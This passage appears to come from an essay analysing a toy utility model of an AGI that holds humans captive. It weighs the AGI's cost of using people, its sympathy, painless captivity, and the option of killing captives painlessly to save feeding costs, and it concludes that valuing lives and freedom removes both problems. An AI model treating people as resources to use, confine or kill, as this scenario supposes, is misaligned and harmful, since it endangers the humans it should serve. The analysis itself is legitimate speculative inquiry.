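The fall in cost from 50 to 0.5 does most to end the use of humans, and it requires only good machines. For sympathy alone to have the same effect, *w* would have to rise to 5. The AGI would then give up five units of what it wanted in order to spare a human one unit of suffering, which few people would do even for their friends.

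Making captivity painless has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. In this model, an AGI that is very good at relieving suffering has almost no reason to free anyone. In the last row, it keeps humans even though it has hardly any use for them, because they no longer suffer enough to justify even the small loss from releasing them.

Because the model gives no weight to killing, an AGI that has stopped using people could also kill them painlessly to save the cost of feeding them.

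Both problems disappear if the AGI also values people's lives and their freedom to run them. Suppose it values these at 60 units, on top of any suffering it averts. It would then give up a use worth 50 units to it even if captivity were painless, and it would need a reason worth more than 60 to kill anyone.
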